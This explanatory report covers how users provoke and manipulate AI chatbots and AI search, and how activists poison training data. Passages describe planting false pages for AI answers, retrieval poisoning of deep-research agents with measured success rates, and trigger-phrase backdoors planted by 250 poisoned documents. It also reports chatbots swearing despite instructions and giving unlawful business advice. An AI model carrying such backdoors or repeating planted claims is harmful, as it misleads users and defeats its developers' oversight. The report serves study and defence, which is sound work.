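- In 18% the user was testing its technical abilities, for example by repeating a sentence or making deliberate typing errors.
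- In 20% the user was testing its response to hate speech, harassment or a controversial social issue.

The remaining users mostly wanted to make Luda submissive or pretend to date it, and a few tried to extract private information. In some chats about hateful or controversial subjects, Luda raised the subject first, and the user was astonished. Some everyday questions, such as where to have chicken delivered, also led Luda to give what looked like private information.

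These percentages do not describe all of Luda's users. People tend to post their most surprising chats, which probably inflates the share of provocations. But Cho and colleagues stopped collecting chats just before trolls arrived on the forum in large numbers, which has the opposite effect. The researchers who labelled the chats agreed only moderately about what each user intended.

Scatter Lab at first defended Luda. Kim said the company had expected abuse and that keyword filters could not stop all of it. After the hateful answers and complaints about leaked personal data, the company apologised, suspended the service and decided to discard both the database and the conversation model (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021, and a new version of Luda came out in 2022.

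Some people blamed the users, but Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the web portal Daum, blamed Scatter Lab for releasing a service that fell below accepted social standards. That seems right for the chatbot's answers to plain questions, but blaming the company alone is less convincing where users had worked out euphemisms to get around its filters.

### When the model stays fixed

Most chatbots now work more like Luda than like Tay as it is popularly described. The developer trains a model, releases it and doesn't change its parameters until the next version, so a crowd can do much less in a day.

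Older chatbots that let users teach them replies were exposed to this kind of abuse. SimSimi, which dates from 2002, was banned in Thailand in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. When a chatbot runs on a fixed model, users who persuade it to swear don't change how it responds to the next customer, unless the model is later trained on those conversations.

But a crowd still gets more tries than one person. Suppose that each try has a probability *p* of producing an embarrassing answer, and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

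1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, 5,000 tries have about a 99% chance of producing at least one bad answer. This is only a rough guide, because people copy one another's methods and their tries are therefore not independent. But it does explain why a company can test a chatbot hundreds of times and still see something awful on social media in its first week, when the public has tried many more times than the company did.

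One annoyed user can be enough to make a chatbot embarrass its owner. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a parcel through the chatbot of DPD, a delivery company. The chatbot could not locate the parcel or put Beauchamp through to a human. "I was getting so frustrated at all the things it couldn't do", Beauchamp said, according to Barrhead News. Beauchamp then tried to find out what it could do. The chatbot wrote a poem about its own uselessness, called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, and swore when Beauchamp asked it to, despite an instruction not to.

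DPD blamed an error after a system update and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. The chatbot appeared to be working again by the following Monday, according to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). A faulty update might explain the swearing, but the poem needs less explanation because language models readily write poems on request.

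Beauchamp planted no data and changed nothing for other customers. The post that made the chat famous criticised DPD for replacing its customer service chat with "an AI robot thing", but it began as a complaint about a parcel. The incident also differed from Tay because Tay's tweets appeared publicly on Microsoft's account, while DPD's chatbot replied in private and embarrassed the company only through screenshots. A screenshot can leave out the requests that led up to an answer, and usually only the company has the full record.

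A US government site had similar trouble in February 2026. A Super Bowl advertisement sent viewers to realfood.gov, where the Department of Health and Human Services offered an "Ask" box for nutrition questions. The box passed questions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*. Anonymous users of the social network Bluesky tried absurd questions and alerted reporters. 404 Media reported the results in *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*. The site also answered a question about the most nutritious part of the human body.

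Users asked absurd questions, and the system answered them as though they were normal. The site had told visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". The site stopped naming Grok after reporters sent the administration questions, according to Government Executive (2026), though removing the name does not change the answers.

Reporters found that New York City's chatbot for business owners, without any provocation, gave advice that would lead businesses to break the law, for example by taking a cut of employees' tips. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, listed the chatbot among possible budget savings in January 2026, and that a spokesperson confirmed the city planned to take it down. This failure was more serious than a rude poem because a business owner could have followed the advice in good faith.

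### Guarding a chatbot until it is useless

Users can also damage a chatbot without getting it to say much. In August 2025 Mark Sewards, a Labour MP in Leeds, launched an AI version of himself that answered constituents in a copy of his voice. Neural Voice, a local startup, had built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and added Sewards' speeches, political positions and usual answers to casework questions.

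Sewards expected journalists to try to break "AI Mark", so he gave it to them first. PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* describes an hour-long attempt in which the chatbot wrote a haiku about Nigel Farage, leader of the rival party Reform UK, and a dating profile for Sewards, who is married with children. It refused to insult other politicians or rank the parties. A Washington Post reporter found it clunky and evasive but did not catch it in any missteps, according to The Nightly's *A British politician made an AI clone of himself*.

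Members of the public tried harder. In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards writes that some "spent hours" on it. One person held long conversations with the chatbot, trying to make it endorse a repressive regime, but it never did. The subject was political, though Sewards does not say what the person wanted to prove.

Sewards nevertheless kept tightening the restrictions. After thousands of conversations, AI Mark responded only to certain key phrases, which made it hard to tell from a basic chatbot. Sewards also read every transcript in case a constituent's question had gone unanswered, so the tool saved no time. He later retired it because of its limited functionality, the West Leeds Dispatch reported.

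The people trying to break AI Mark were only partly responsible for its failure. Its owner had to read every conversation, so it might have failed even with polite users. But the restrictions that kept it from saying something disgraceful also made it less useful to people with ordinary questions, such as ones about potholes. *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* (Olson, 2025) reports that some companies have begun to abandon open-ended chatbots because of related worries about liability and about users who push the bots off topic.

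## Planting false pages for AI search to repeat

In the 2000s, pranksters and political activists manipulated Google's ordinary search results through "Google bombing". Google ranked pages partly by the links to them and the words in those links. If enough bloggers linked the words "crocodile smuggler" to a small-town mayor's official page, a search for that phrase could return the mayor's page first, even if the phrase appeared nowhere on it.

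A Google bomb usually needed many websites to cooperate, and it only put a misplaced link in the search results. Anyone who clicked the link found the target's ordinary page. An AI search summary can state the false claim itself, and sometimes one planted page is enough to cause this.

### The hot-dog champion

One such page was the made-up hot-dog ranking of technology journalists. Thomas Germain, a technology columnist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing it for a personal website in February 2026. It ranked Germain first, citing an imaginary championship in South Dakota. Below him, it listed some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear.

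Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the AI answers above Google's search results, soon repeated the ranking, according to the passage Schneier on Security quotes. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes said that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line denying that it was satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

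That last observation is only suggestive, because chatbots' answers vary and Germain was not running a controlled test. For the same reasons, Claude's success on this one subject does not show that it would resist other planted pages. The experiment does show that one person with a website and no technical skill could get a false claim into AI answers from two of the largest AI companies.

### The president and the rabies

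The Reddit community r/poisonAI plants false stories. It began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by June, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Members post absurd news, such as a claim that US regulators have ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup, and other members reply as if it were true. Tom's Guide says the aim is to show how readily AI models present falsehoods as fact. Schurter (2026), in the Swiss news report *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, calls the campaign deliberate sabotage meant to draw attention to problems with AI. These aims fit the definition of hacktivist poisoning, although many members may simply enjoy the joke.

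The members' favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Dozens of posts mourned him, and somebody forged a tribute from Donald Trump, according to RTVI's Russian-language report *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*. In a later version, Trump had supposedly died too, on June 7, 2026, after Vance bit him on the advice of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. In one post that Gray reprints, Vance was 205 years old, and Kennedy's medical evidence was an article he had written at 14, in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet.

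Later that month DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told at least some users that Trump had died of rabies on June 7. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited two sources, an article on a site called WKNA49 and a report from ABC News. The ABC report was genuine but was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and RTVI notes that it did not mention Trump or Vance. DuckDuckGo includes links so that users can check an answer, but a user who saw ABC News cited and did not click the link would have had more reason to believe the false claim.

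DuckDuckGo wrote on Reddit, "Ok, we got ducked on this one," according to The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*. In a second reply, the company said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and that the company had fixed the answer and would make updates to handle such situations better. The anti-AI campaign had embarrassed a company that, as RTVI points out, presents itself as an alternative for people tired of Google's AI and had promoted a browser extension earlier that month as free of AI-generated junk.

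It is hard to tell how many people the false answer reached. The Western Journal describes a screenshot in which a user asks "When did Trump die of rabies?" The question presupposes the death, and hardly anybody would ask it without having heard the joke. Gray reports that the false answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be more serious, because somebody who had heard a rumour might well ask that.

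Gray quotes the media researcher Robbie Fordyce calling such attacks "pretty effective", but the rabies campaign had more mixed results. RTVI reports that Brave, a small browser company, had a similar problem with its AI. It also describes members of r/poisonAI complaining, in character, that several AI models' answers presented Vance as alive and the story as satirical misinformation. One member demanded that Google fix its AI's tactlessness. Though made in jest, these complaints suggest that the campaign failed on at least some of the larger systems.

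### A television station that closed in 1955

News outlets disagree about what WKNA49 is. Tom's Guide calls it an official news channel that had reported Trump's death as real. RTVI describes it as a fake outlet that looks like a local broadcaster in West Virginia, publishes AI-generated articles and uses screenshots from r/poisonAI. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) also calls it a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, while The Western Journal calls it satirical.

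Tom's Guide was wrong, because a television station called WKNA did broadcast on channel 49 in Charleston, West Virginia, though only from October 1953 to February 1955. The call sign now belongs to a radio station in Ohio. The website apparently took the name of a station that had been off the air for 71 years, which would make it look more plausible to anybody who checked whether WKNA had ever existed.

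The mistake has already spread. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, also reports that a news channel spread the story. The entry's text is AI-generated.

It is less clear who ran WKNA49 and why. If a member of r/poisonAI built it, the article was a second planted page. If it was an unrelated site that collected Reddit stories to attract visitors, the campaign succeeded partly by luck. Either is possible because such sites cost almost nothing to make. Futurism's *An Entire "Local Newspaper" Just Shut Down* reports that the owner of a different group of fake local news sites said each one took a $10 web address, some AI tools and less than 20 minutes.

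The article's wording suggests that software rewrote a Reddit post without detecting the joke. In the passage that Tom's Guide quotes, the crayon and the colouring sheet have become "literature Kennedy produced during his youth", and the advice comes from "sources familiar with the situation". The new version is still ridiculous, but it reads like a news report and lacks some of the most obvious signs of a joke. A search tool that found both the Reddit posts and the article might also have counted them as two sources when there was only one.

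### The chance of a mention

The rabies story was one success, and nobody counted the attempts that failed. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how often planted text works on deep-research agents. These programs break a question into many web searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. The agent makes up its own search terms, which change from run to run. An outsider therefore cannot know exactly what it will look for, which ought to make it a difficult target.

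The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included Mexican restaurants near Austin, dating apps, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast contract. People value strangers' advice on these subjects and somebody could profit from faking it, so the results do not describe web searches in general. User-generated content, mostly from Reddit, made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages the agents retrieved.

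The agents also kept finding the same pages. To measure this, the researchers defined the recurrence of a page *u* within a topic as

ρ(*u*) = (questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves *u*) ÷ (all questions on the topic)

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one product comparison, which gives that video a recurrence of 1. Someone who added text to a page with high recurrence could reach people who asked about the topic in many different ways. However, recurrence only measures how consistently a page is retrieved across questions, and the agent might still ignore the page.

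To find out, the researchers wrote software that intercepted search results on their way to the agent. For each topic it added about 13 words, promoting an invented product or business, to the excerpt from the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often. Nothing changed on the live web, and if a search did not return the chosen page, the agent never received the planted words. The researchers call it exposure when the agent did receive them, and a mention when the invented name appeared in the finished report. The two are related by

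P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

where the last term is the chance of a mention counted only among the runs with exposure. Normally one would have to add the mentions that occur without any exposure. There were none, as one would expect for products that did not exist. With a real restaurant the sum would be less tidy, because an agent might recommend it anyway.

Co-STORM was exposed in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the invention in 50.6% of those:

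0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or about 31% of all runs.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 38–51% as the share of all reports that cite the planted text. The detailed results and the introduction both give that range as the rate of mentions among runs that were already exposed (the third column). Across all runs, 13 planted words on one page were enough to get the invention into 22–37% of reports.

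A system can also cite a planted page without repeating its claim. Co-STORM always cited the page when exposed to it, but mentioned the invention only about half the time. Co-STORM stores every search excerpt it receives, whereas OmniThink keeps only the passages that best match each part of its report. This is probably why OmniThink was the most resistant to planted pages.

In a further test, the agents read entire Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of what they retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the exposed reports mentioned the invention. (The abstract mislabels this range in the same way.) The agents discarded some passages for irrelevance or length, but none of them checked whether one comment in a thread was less trustworthy than the rest.

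Another reason, Triedman said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, is that language models tend to be persuaded by short text that closely resembles the user's question. Zhang told 404 Media that the models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. That claim is probably a little too strong, because the agents in the study were much harder to persuade on some topics than on others.

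### A supplement that does not exist

When moderators of a supplement community on Reddit complained of this kind of manipulation, the researchers ran a new test with 460 questions adapted from such communities. Most of the questions were about substances that US regulators have not approved, and the planted text promoted a compound that does not exist.

The text reached Co-STORM in 99 of the 460 runs, and 46 of its reports (10%) named the fake compound. In runs where the text reached it, Co-STORM named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to its rate in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower than in that experiment because these questions were more varied, so no page came up as often.

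The researchers describe this as the agent recommending the compound, but they counted reports that contained its name, which could include reports that advised against it. Even so, a person deciding what to take could come away thinking the compound was real. A false story about rabid politicians is much less likely to hurt its readers.

### Why invented things are easier

A false page competes with few others if it is about the mayor of a small town, and with none if its subject is invented. The South Dakota hot-dog championship was invented, so no genuine page about it existed to outrank Germain's, and no page denied that it had taken place because nobody had a reason to write one.

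Heavy news coverage of a person gives little protection against planted pages if no reputable source has answered the particular question. Few people receive more coverage than Trump, but a search about him dying of rabies favours pages that mention both, and reputable news sites had no reason to address that claim until June 2026. The search tool found a fabricated article and a true one about a man in Ohio.

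Google made a related point in May 2024 when defending AI Overviews, which had given some ridiculous answers. One was to add glue to pizza sauce, which the Cornell paper traces to an 11-year-old Reddit joke not meant to deceive an AI. A Google spokesperson said the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience, Fortune (2024) reported. This was probably true, and it is somewhat reassuring about how many people see such answers. Planted pages are still a concern because they face the least competition on uncommon queries, and whoever plants a page can choose the query.

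Publicity tends to make false pages less effective. By February 25, 2026, a reader of Schneier on Security had asked Grok about hot-dog-eating journalists and been told that Germain's article was a deliberate fake. News coverage of the stunt had supplied accurate pages that were previously missing. Nobody had tested Grok before the coverage, so this is only an anecdote, but it is plausible that the coverage changed the answer. Because hacktivists want people to notice the false answer, they will usually help to correct it.

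The Cornell experiments, however, targeted popular subjects: restaurants and dating apps. The researchers attached an invented name to a common question, so the planted text could reach people who had never heard of the name. This was easy because nothing in the search results contradicted the invented name, and a recommendation for one more restaurant looks normal.

The planted text was less effective on some topics. The three agents mentioned an invented alternative to the American Automobile Association's roadside assistance in 45% to 100% of exposed runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The researchers guess that language models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies, but the number of runs on each topic was small. For weight-loss supplements, the text never reached any of the agents, because their searches hardly ever returned the same user-generated page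 twice. The researchers think health authorities' websites may dominate that subject.

These tests used only fictional products and businesses, so the results do not show how hard it would be to make AI search contradict an established fact. Better evidence comes from the audit of the Pravda network, whose pages had little influence on well-covered subjects.

### What is known about commercial systems

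The Cornell researchers put the same 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and looked at which pages the finished reports cited. They did not attack any commercial product, because they could not intercept the searches that run on OpenAI's or Google's computers and considered it unethical to put false text on the live web, where people might find it.

Gemini's reports cited user-generated pages 623 times in 5,157 citations, or 12.1%, and 102 of those pages came up for more than one question on the same topic. OpenAI's reports cited such pages three times in 748 citations, or 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell conclude that Gemini is potentially vulnerable. The evidence supports that cautious conclusion but not a stronger one, because a citation shows that Gemini used a page, not that it would have repeated a sentence planted there. OpenAI's low figure doesn't prove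 that its reports are safe, since a page can influence a report that does not cite it.

The three open agents all wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that also powered AI Mark. By late 2026 it was well behind the best models. Those models may be better at detecting when a product's only mention is one anonymous comment, but the experiment cannot establish whether they are. Germain and r/poisonAI did fool commercial systems, but their stunts don't show how often such attempts succeed.

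The simulation also left out some difficulties of a real attack. The researchers did not test how long planted comments survive before moderators delete them, or how search results change over time. But they put the planted text at the end of each page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, so a real attacker might do better in that respect.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to ignore websites that anyone can write on. When the researchers blocked eight such platforms in Co-STORM, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automated grader's average score for the reports from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

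The paper concludes that blocking makes the reports worse, but 0.04 points is a tiny loss for removing this whole line of attack. The researchers reply that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand experience. Customers who have tried to cancel a Comcast contract, for example, may well know things the company's website leaves out. The study did not measure the loss of such knowledge, so how much blocking harms the reports is still uncertain. Fordyce told Gray that AI companies are willing to accept some poisoning in return for the human writing they get from Reddit.

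Blocking Reddit might not have protected DuckDuckGo, because its answer cited WKNA49, a separate website. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed list of blocked platforms misses other places where strangers can publish.

A developer could instead have a second language model check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and that checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not report how many planted texts the check would catch. It would also wrongly reject some honest comments that praise a product.

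Statistical filters that need less computing power did badly. One common kind measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and discards text that scores too high. This can catch attacks that rely on strings of gibberish. But the planted text in this study was smooth, machine-written prose that was more predictable than what real Reddit users write, so the filter would tend to remove the real users' posts instead. The best of three such detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Results might differ for a campaign whose members write nonsense by hand.

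Poisoning is also hard to detect by checking the finished report. The researchers compared each poisoned report with a clean one on the same question, and the two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic. Adding a sentence about a restaurant leaves the rest of the report unchanged, so the report as a whole looks normal.

None of these tests covered the more basic check of whether each cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. This check would have removed the ABC News link from DuckDuckGo's answer, since the ABC report did not mention Trump, but not the link to WKNA49, whose article did contain the claim. To reject that link, the software would have had to assess whether the site was trustworthy or look for a second source that had not copied the first.

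For now, Reddit's volunteer moderators and Wikipedia's editors make much of that judgement. Triedman told 404 Media that AI systems effectively rely on them to decide what to trust, just as companies and pranksters are giving them more to remove. Zhang added that a moderator cannot reasonably ban someone from praising a restaurant just because an AI might read it.

A Reddit spokesperson told Gray that the company now uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour, and that with recent improvements it had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. The spokesperson also cited a rule against AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events. As quoted, that rule would not cover a joke about rabies written by a person. In August, r/poisonAI was still open, with about 46,000 members.

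## Corrupting training data as a protest

A stunt like the rabies story produces a screenshot within days or weeks. People who corrupt training data may wait much longer for a model that learned from it, and may never find out whether their changes made any difference. Some accept this because they want to make AI models worse, not just get one embarrassing answer.

### Poison Fountain

The best-known campaign of this kind, Poison Fountain, became public in January 2026. Its organisers wrote on their website that they shared neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. In response, they wrote, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

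An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore names none of the members or companies, so readers cannot check this. The insider also argued that "what's left is weapons" because nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

Website owners take part by sending AI crawlers to Poison Fountain's service, which generates a new piece of text or code for every request. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reproduce samples from the service, including a news report and a piece of code that both look normal at a glance. The report describes a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The code should save a list if there is one, but it tries to save the list only when there isn't one.

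The members of r/poisonAI wanted AI systems to repeat particular absurd claims, and they could see when that happened. Poison Fountain is attempting general poisoning, which is harder to carry out. Its errors are mostly unrelated to one another, so no single wrong answer would show that the campaign had worked.

### What 250 documents did

The best evidence that a few planted pages can change a large model comes from an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoning pre-training data, and it is the source of the 250-document figure that Graf and colleagues cite. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

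Larger models normally train on more text. The researchers used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

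The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally without it. The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the phrase, and measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the output. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training, but the attack did not work with 100.

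The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a minute share of the largest model's training data:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked no better on the smallest model. This surprised researchers, who had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1% of the data, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would require about 155,000 documents of the same length.

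The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests, so the finding is not limited to gibberish. One test used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and in the other the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds in larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant.

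### A backdoor is not a worse model

Press reports often make this result sound much broader. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) has the subtitle "It takes fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". That is defensible if "mislead" means planting a backdoor, but many readers will take it to mean making the model unreliable. *Why We Should Be Worried About AI*, in the newsletter andmagazine, went much further and claimed that someone can "permanently corrupt any AI model in the world right now".

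Even Nolan's (2025) *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, a more careful report, says that the experiment affected "the largest models on the market". The experiment included none of those models, and the largest it tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* claims success only for the models the researchers tested.

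The experiment does not show that 250 pages can make a model worse in general. Souly and colleagues wanted their models to behave normally when the phrase was absent, and the models did. They would have counted an attack that damaged ordinary writing as a failure.

The attack probably needed only 250 documents because the phrase was rare, so almost nothing else in the training data affected what the model learned to write after it. Someone who wants a model to write worse code has to compete with all the sound code in its training data. The largest model's training data contained about 619,000 tokens for every poisoned one. Planted web pages also have more influence when little else has been written on the subject. Germain's invented hot-dog championship had no competing pages, while the Pravda network had little influence on subjects that major news outlets covered.

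Poison Fountain's documents do not share a rare phrase, and their errors differ. One reverses a condition in a program, and another invents a baseball team. General damage is still possible in principle, since a model trained mostly on faulty code would very likely write worse code. But the number 250 is not an estimate of how much faulty code that would take.

Activists could use a backdoor for a different kind of protest. If they planted one and then published its trigger phrase, anybody could make the chatbot babble and post a screenshot. Anthropic also suggests that someone might put such a phrase on websites to make models unusable when they retrieve those pages. These attacks would embarrass the company or inconvenience its users without making the model less capable.

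Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, was more worried about attacks on people. Mavroudis told Nolan that a backdoor might make a model less helpful to a particular group, identified by the language or interests in their questions. Mavroudis added that a merely "handicapped" model is harder to notice than one that stops responding, which is fairly easy to spot. This is a serious political danger, but the attacker would be trying to harm a minority rather than stop AI.

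### Does the backdoor last?

The word "permanently" in the newsletter is also wrong, at least for the backdoors in this study. When Souly and colleagues continued training their English-to-German model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they had too few cases to explain why.

They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the fine-tuning of a commercial assistant, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites their paper as evidence that such behaviour survives fine-tuning. It examines the harder question of whether poisoned pre-training data can make an AI agent carry out an action the attacker chose, even after the agent's full training. This would be more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish, but it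 would still plant one behaviour rather than make the model worse in general.

Ordinary training can sometimes remove a backdoor by accident. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to make a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. A further round of training on clean human preferences then disabled it. The backdoor was planted during fine-tuning, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so one planted during the pre-training of a much larger model might be harder to remove.

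Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists were altering their work to interfere with AI training well before Poison Fountain. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, began building tools for them after a video call with more than 500 artists, many of whom were distressed that anyone could now generate pictures in their style. His team released one of these tools, Glaze, in March 2023.

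Glaze changes most of an image's pixels slightly. A person sees almost no difference, but Zhao told Communications of the ACM that a realistic portrait can look like a Jackson Pollock to an AI model. A model fine-tuned on the altered images should then imitate the artist's style poorly. Glaze is meant to protect one artist's style, and does little to a model trained on billions of other pictures.

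Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to do damage. It can alter a picture of a cat so that a model detects the features of a dog. If a company trains on enough of these pictures, users who ask for a cat will get a dog. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt the output for one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model. As with the 250 documents, the number is small because the attack is targeted. Corrupting the model's pictures of cats does not by itself make it worse at drawing bridges.

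*Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a deterrent against companies that ignore artists' requests to keep their work out of training data. A company that detects the altered images would presumably leave them out, which is what the artist wanted. But if a company filters out the faulty code from Poison Fountain, the organisers have only created some extra work for the company.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to undo such alterations. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that this protection is hard to make future-proof, and that imitators can still use works an artist published before the tool existed. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze at its strongest public setting, along with two similar tools, and found that none of them protected artists reliably. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to reports of removal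 methods by releasing version 2.1, which it said was more resistant.

The newer evidence is no kinder to the artists. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examined images altered by Glaze and Nightshade with LightShed, a program that estimates the hidden pattern in an image and subtracts it:

cleaned image = altered image − estimated pattern

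This is possible because the alterations are not random noise but have a structure that software can learn to detect.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that removing protection from images may not require specialised software. The researchers gave protected images to ordinary AI image editors with a simple written instruction, and this removed the protection in tests of six schemes. More advanced editors tended to do better. The researchers also tried and failed to design protection that would withstand this method. Their main test of style protection used Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, so the result is strong but indirect evidence about Glaze.

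An artist cannot take back an image that others have already copied, so the protection has to withstand every removal method invented later. Glaze therefore probably does not stop a determined imitator, who needs to clean only a few dozen pictures. Nightshade may hold up better against a company that collects billions of images, since checking or cleaning them all costs money. The illustrator Eva Toorenent, who uses both tools on every new work, told Communications of the ACM that they "give me a sense of security today", even if someone breaks them later.

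### Crawler traps

The best-known crawler trap, or tarpit, is Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025. It produces text with a Markov generator, which picks each word based on what tended to follow the previous words in a sample text. Short phrases sound natural, but the sentences make no sense. The page that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Iocaine, another trap, produces little more than titles, strings of words and links.

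Most website owners who object to AI crawlers probably take the simpler step of blocking them. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so.

### How common is it?

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention all these methods receive. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Four of the communities were about AI in general, and the other 21 existed to oppose, defend or argue about it. A keyword search found 23,913 posts, and a language model, checked against human readers, identified 3,312 of them as anti-AI actions.

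Only 151 of these actions, or 4.6%, involved data poisoning. An "action" here is any post that proposed, announced, asked about or seriously discussed a specific measure, and most of the posts about poisoning, image tools and crawler traps only discussed them. The 4.6% is therefore a share of posts rather than of acts of sabotage.

The researchers also put Nightshade in a separate category with Glaze because it works by altering images. Nightshade came up in 465 of the action posts, and counting all of them as poisoning would raise poisoning's share to at most about 19%. But the keyword search missed most actions that did not name a tool, such as opting out of training, and including those would lower the share.

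Poison Fountain depends heavily on one person. Its developer wrote 53.6% of the 291 posts with a known author in the campaign's Reddit community and 22.9% of the comments, and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. The public part of the campaign looks more like one developer with an audience, though this doesn't contradict the insider's story about a group of AI company employees. Claims that the method works appeared in 39.5% of the community's threads, and doubts appeared in 16.3%.

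Reddit users who discuss these measures do not seem unusually abusive. They were more likely than other users to have posted something toxic, but largely because they posted more and belonged to angrier communities. They were somewhat less likely to have done so than equally active members of the same communities. This fits protest better than trolling, though it does not establish any individual's motive.

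### How much faulty material gets through

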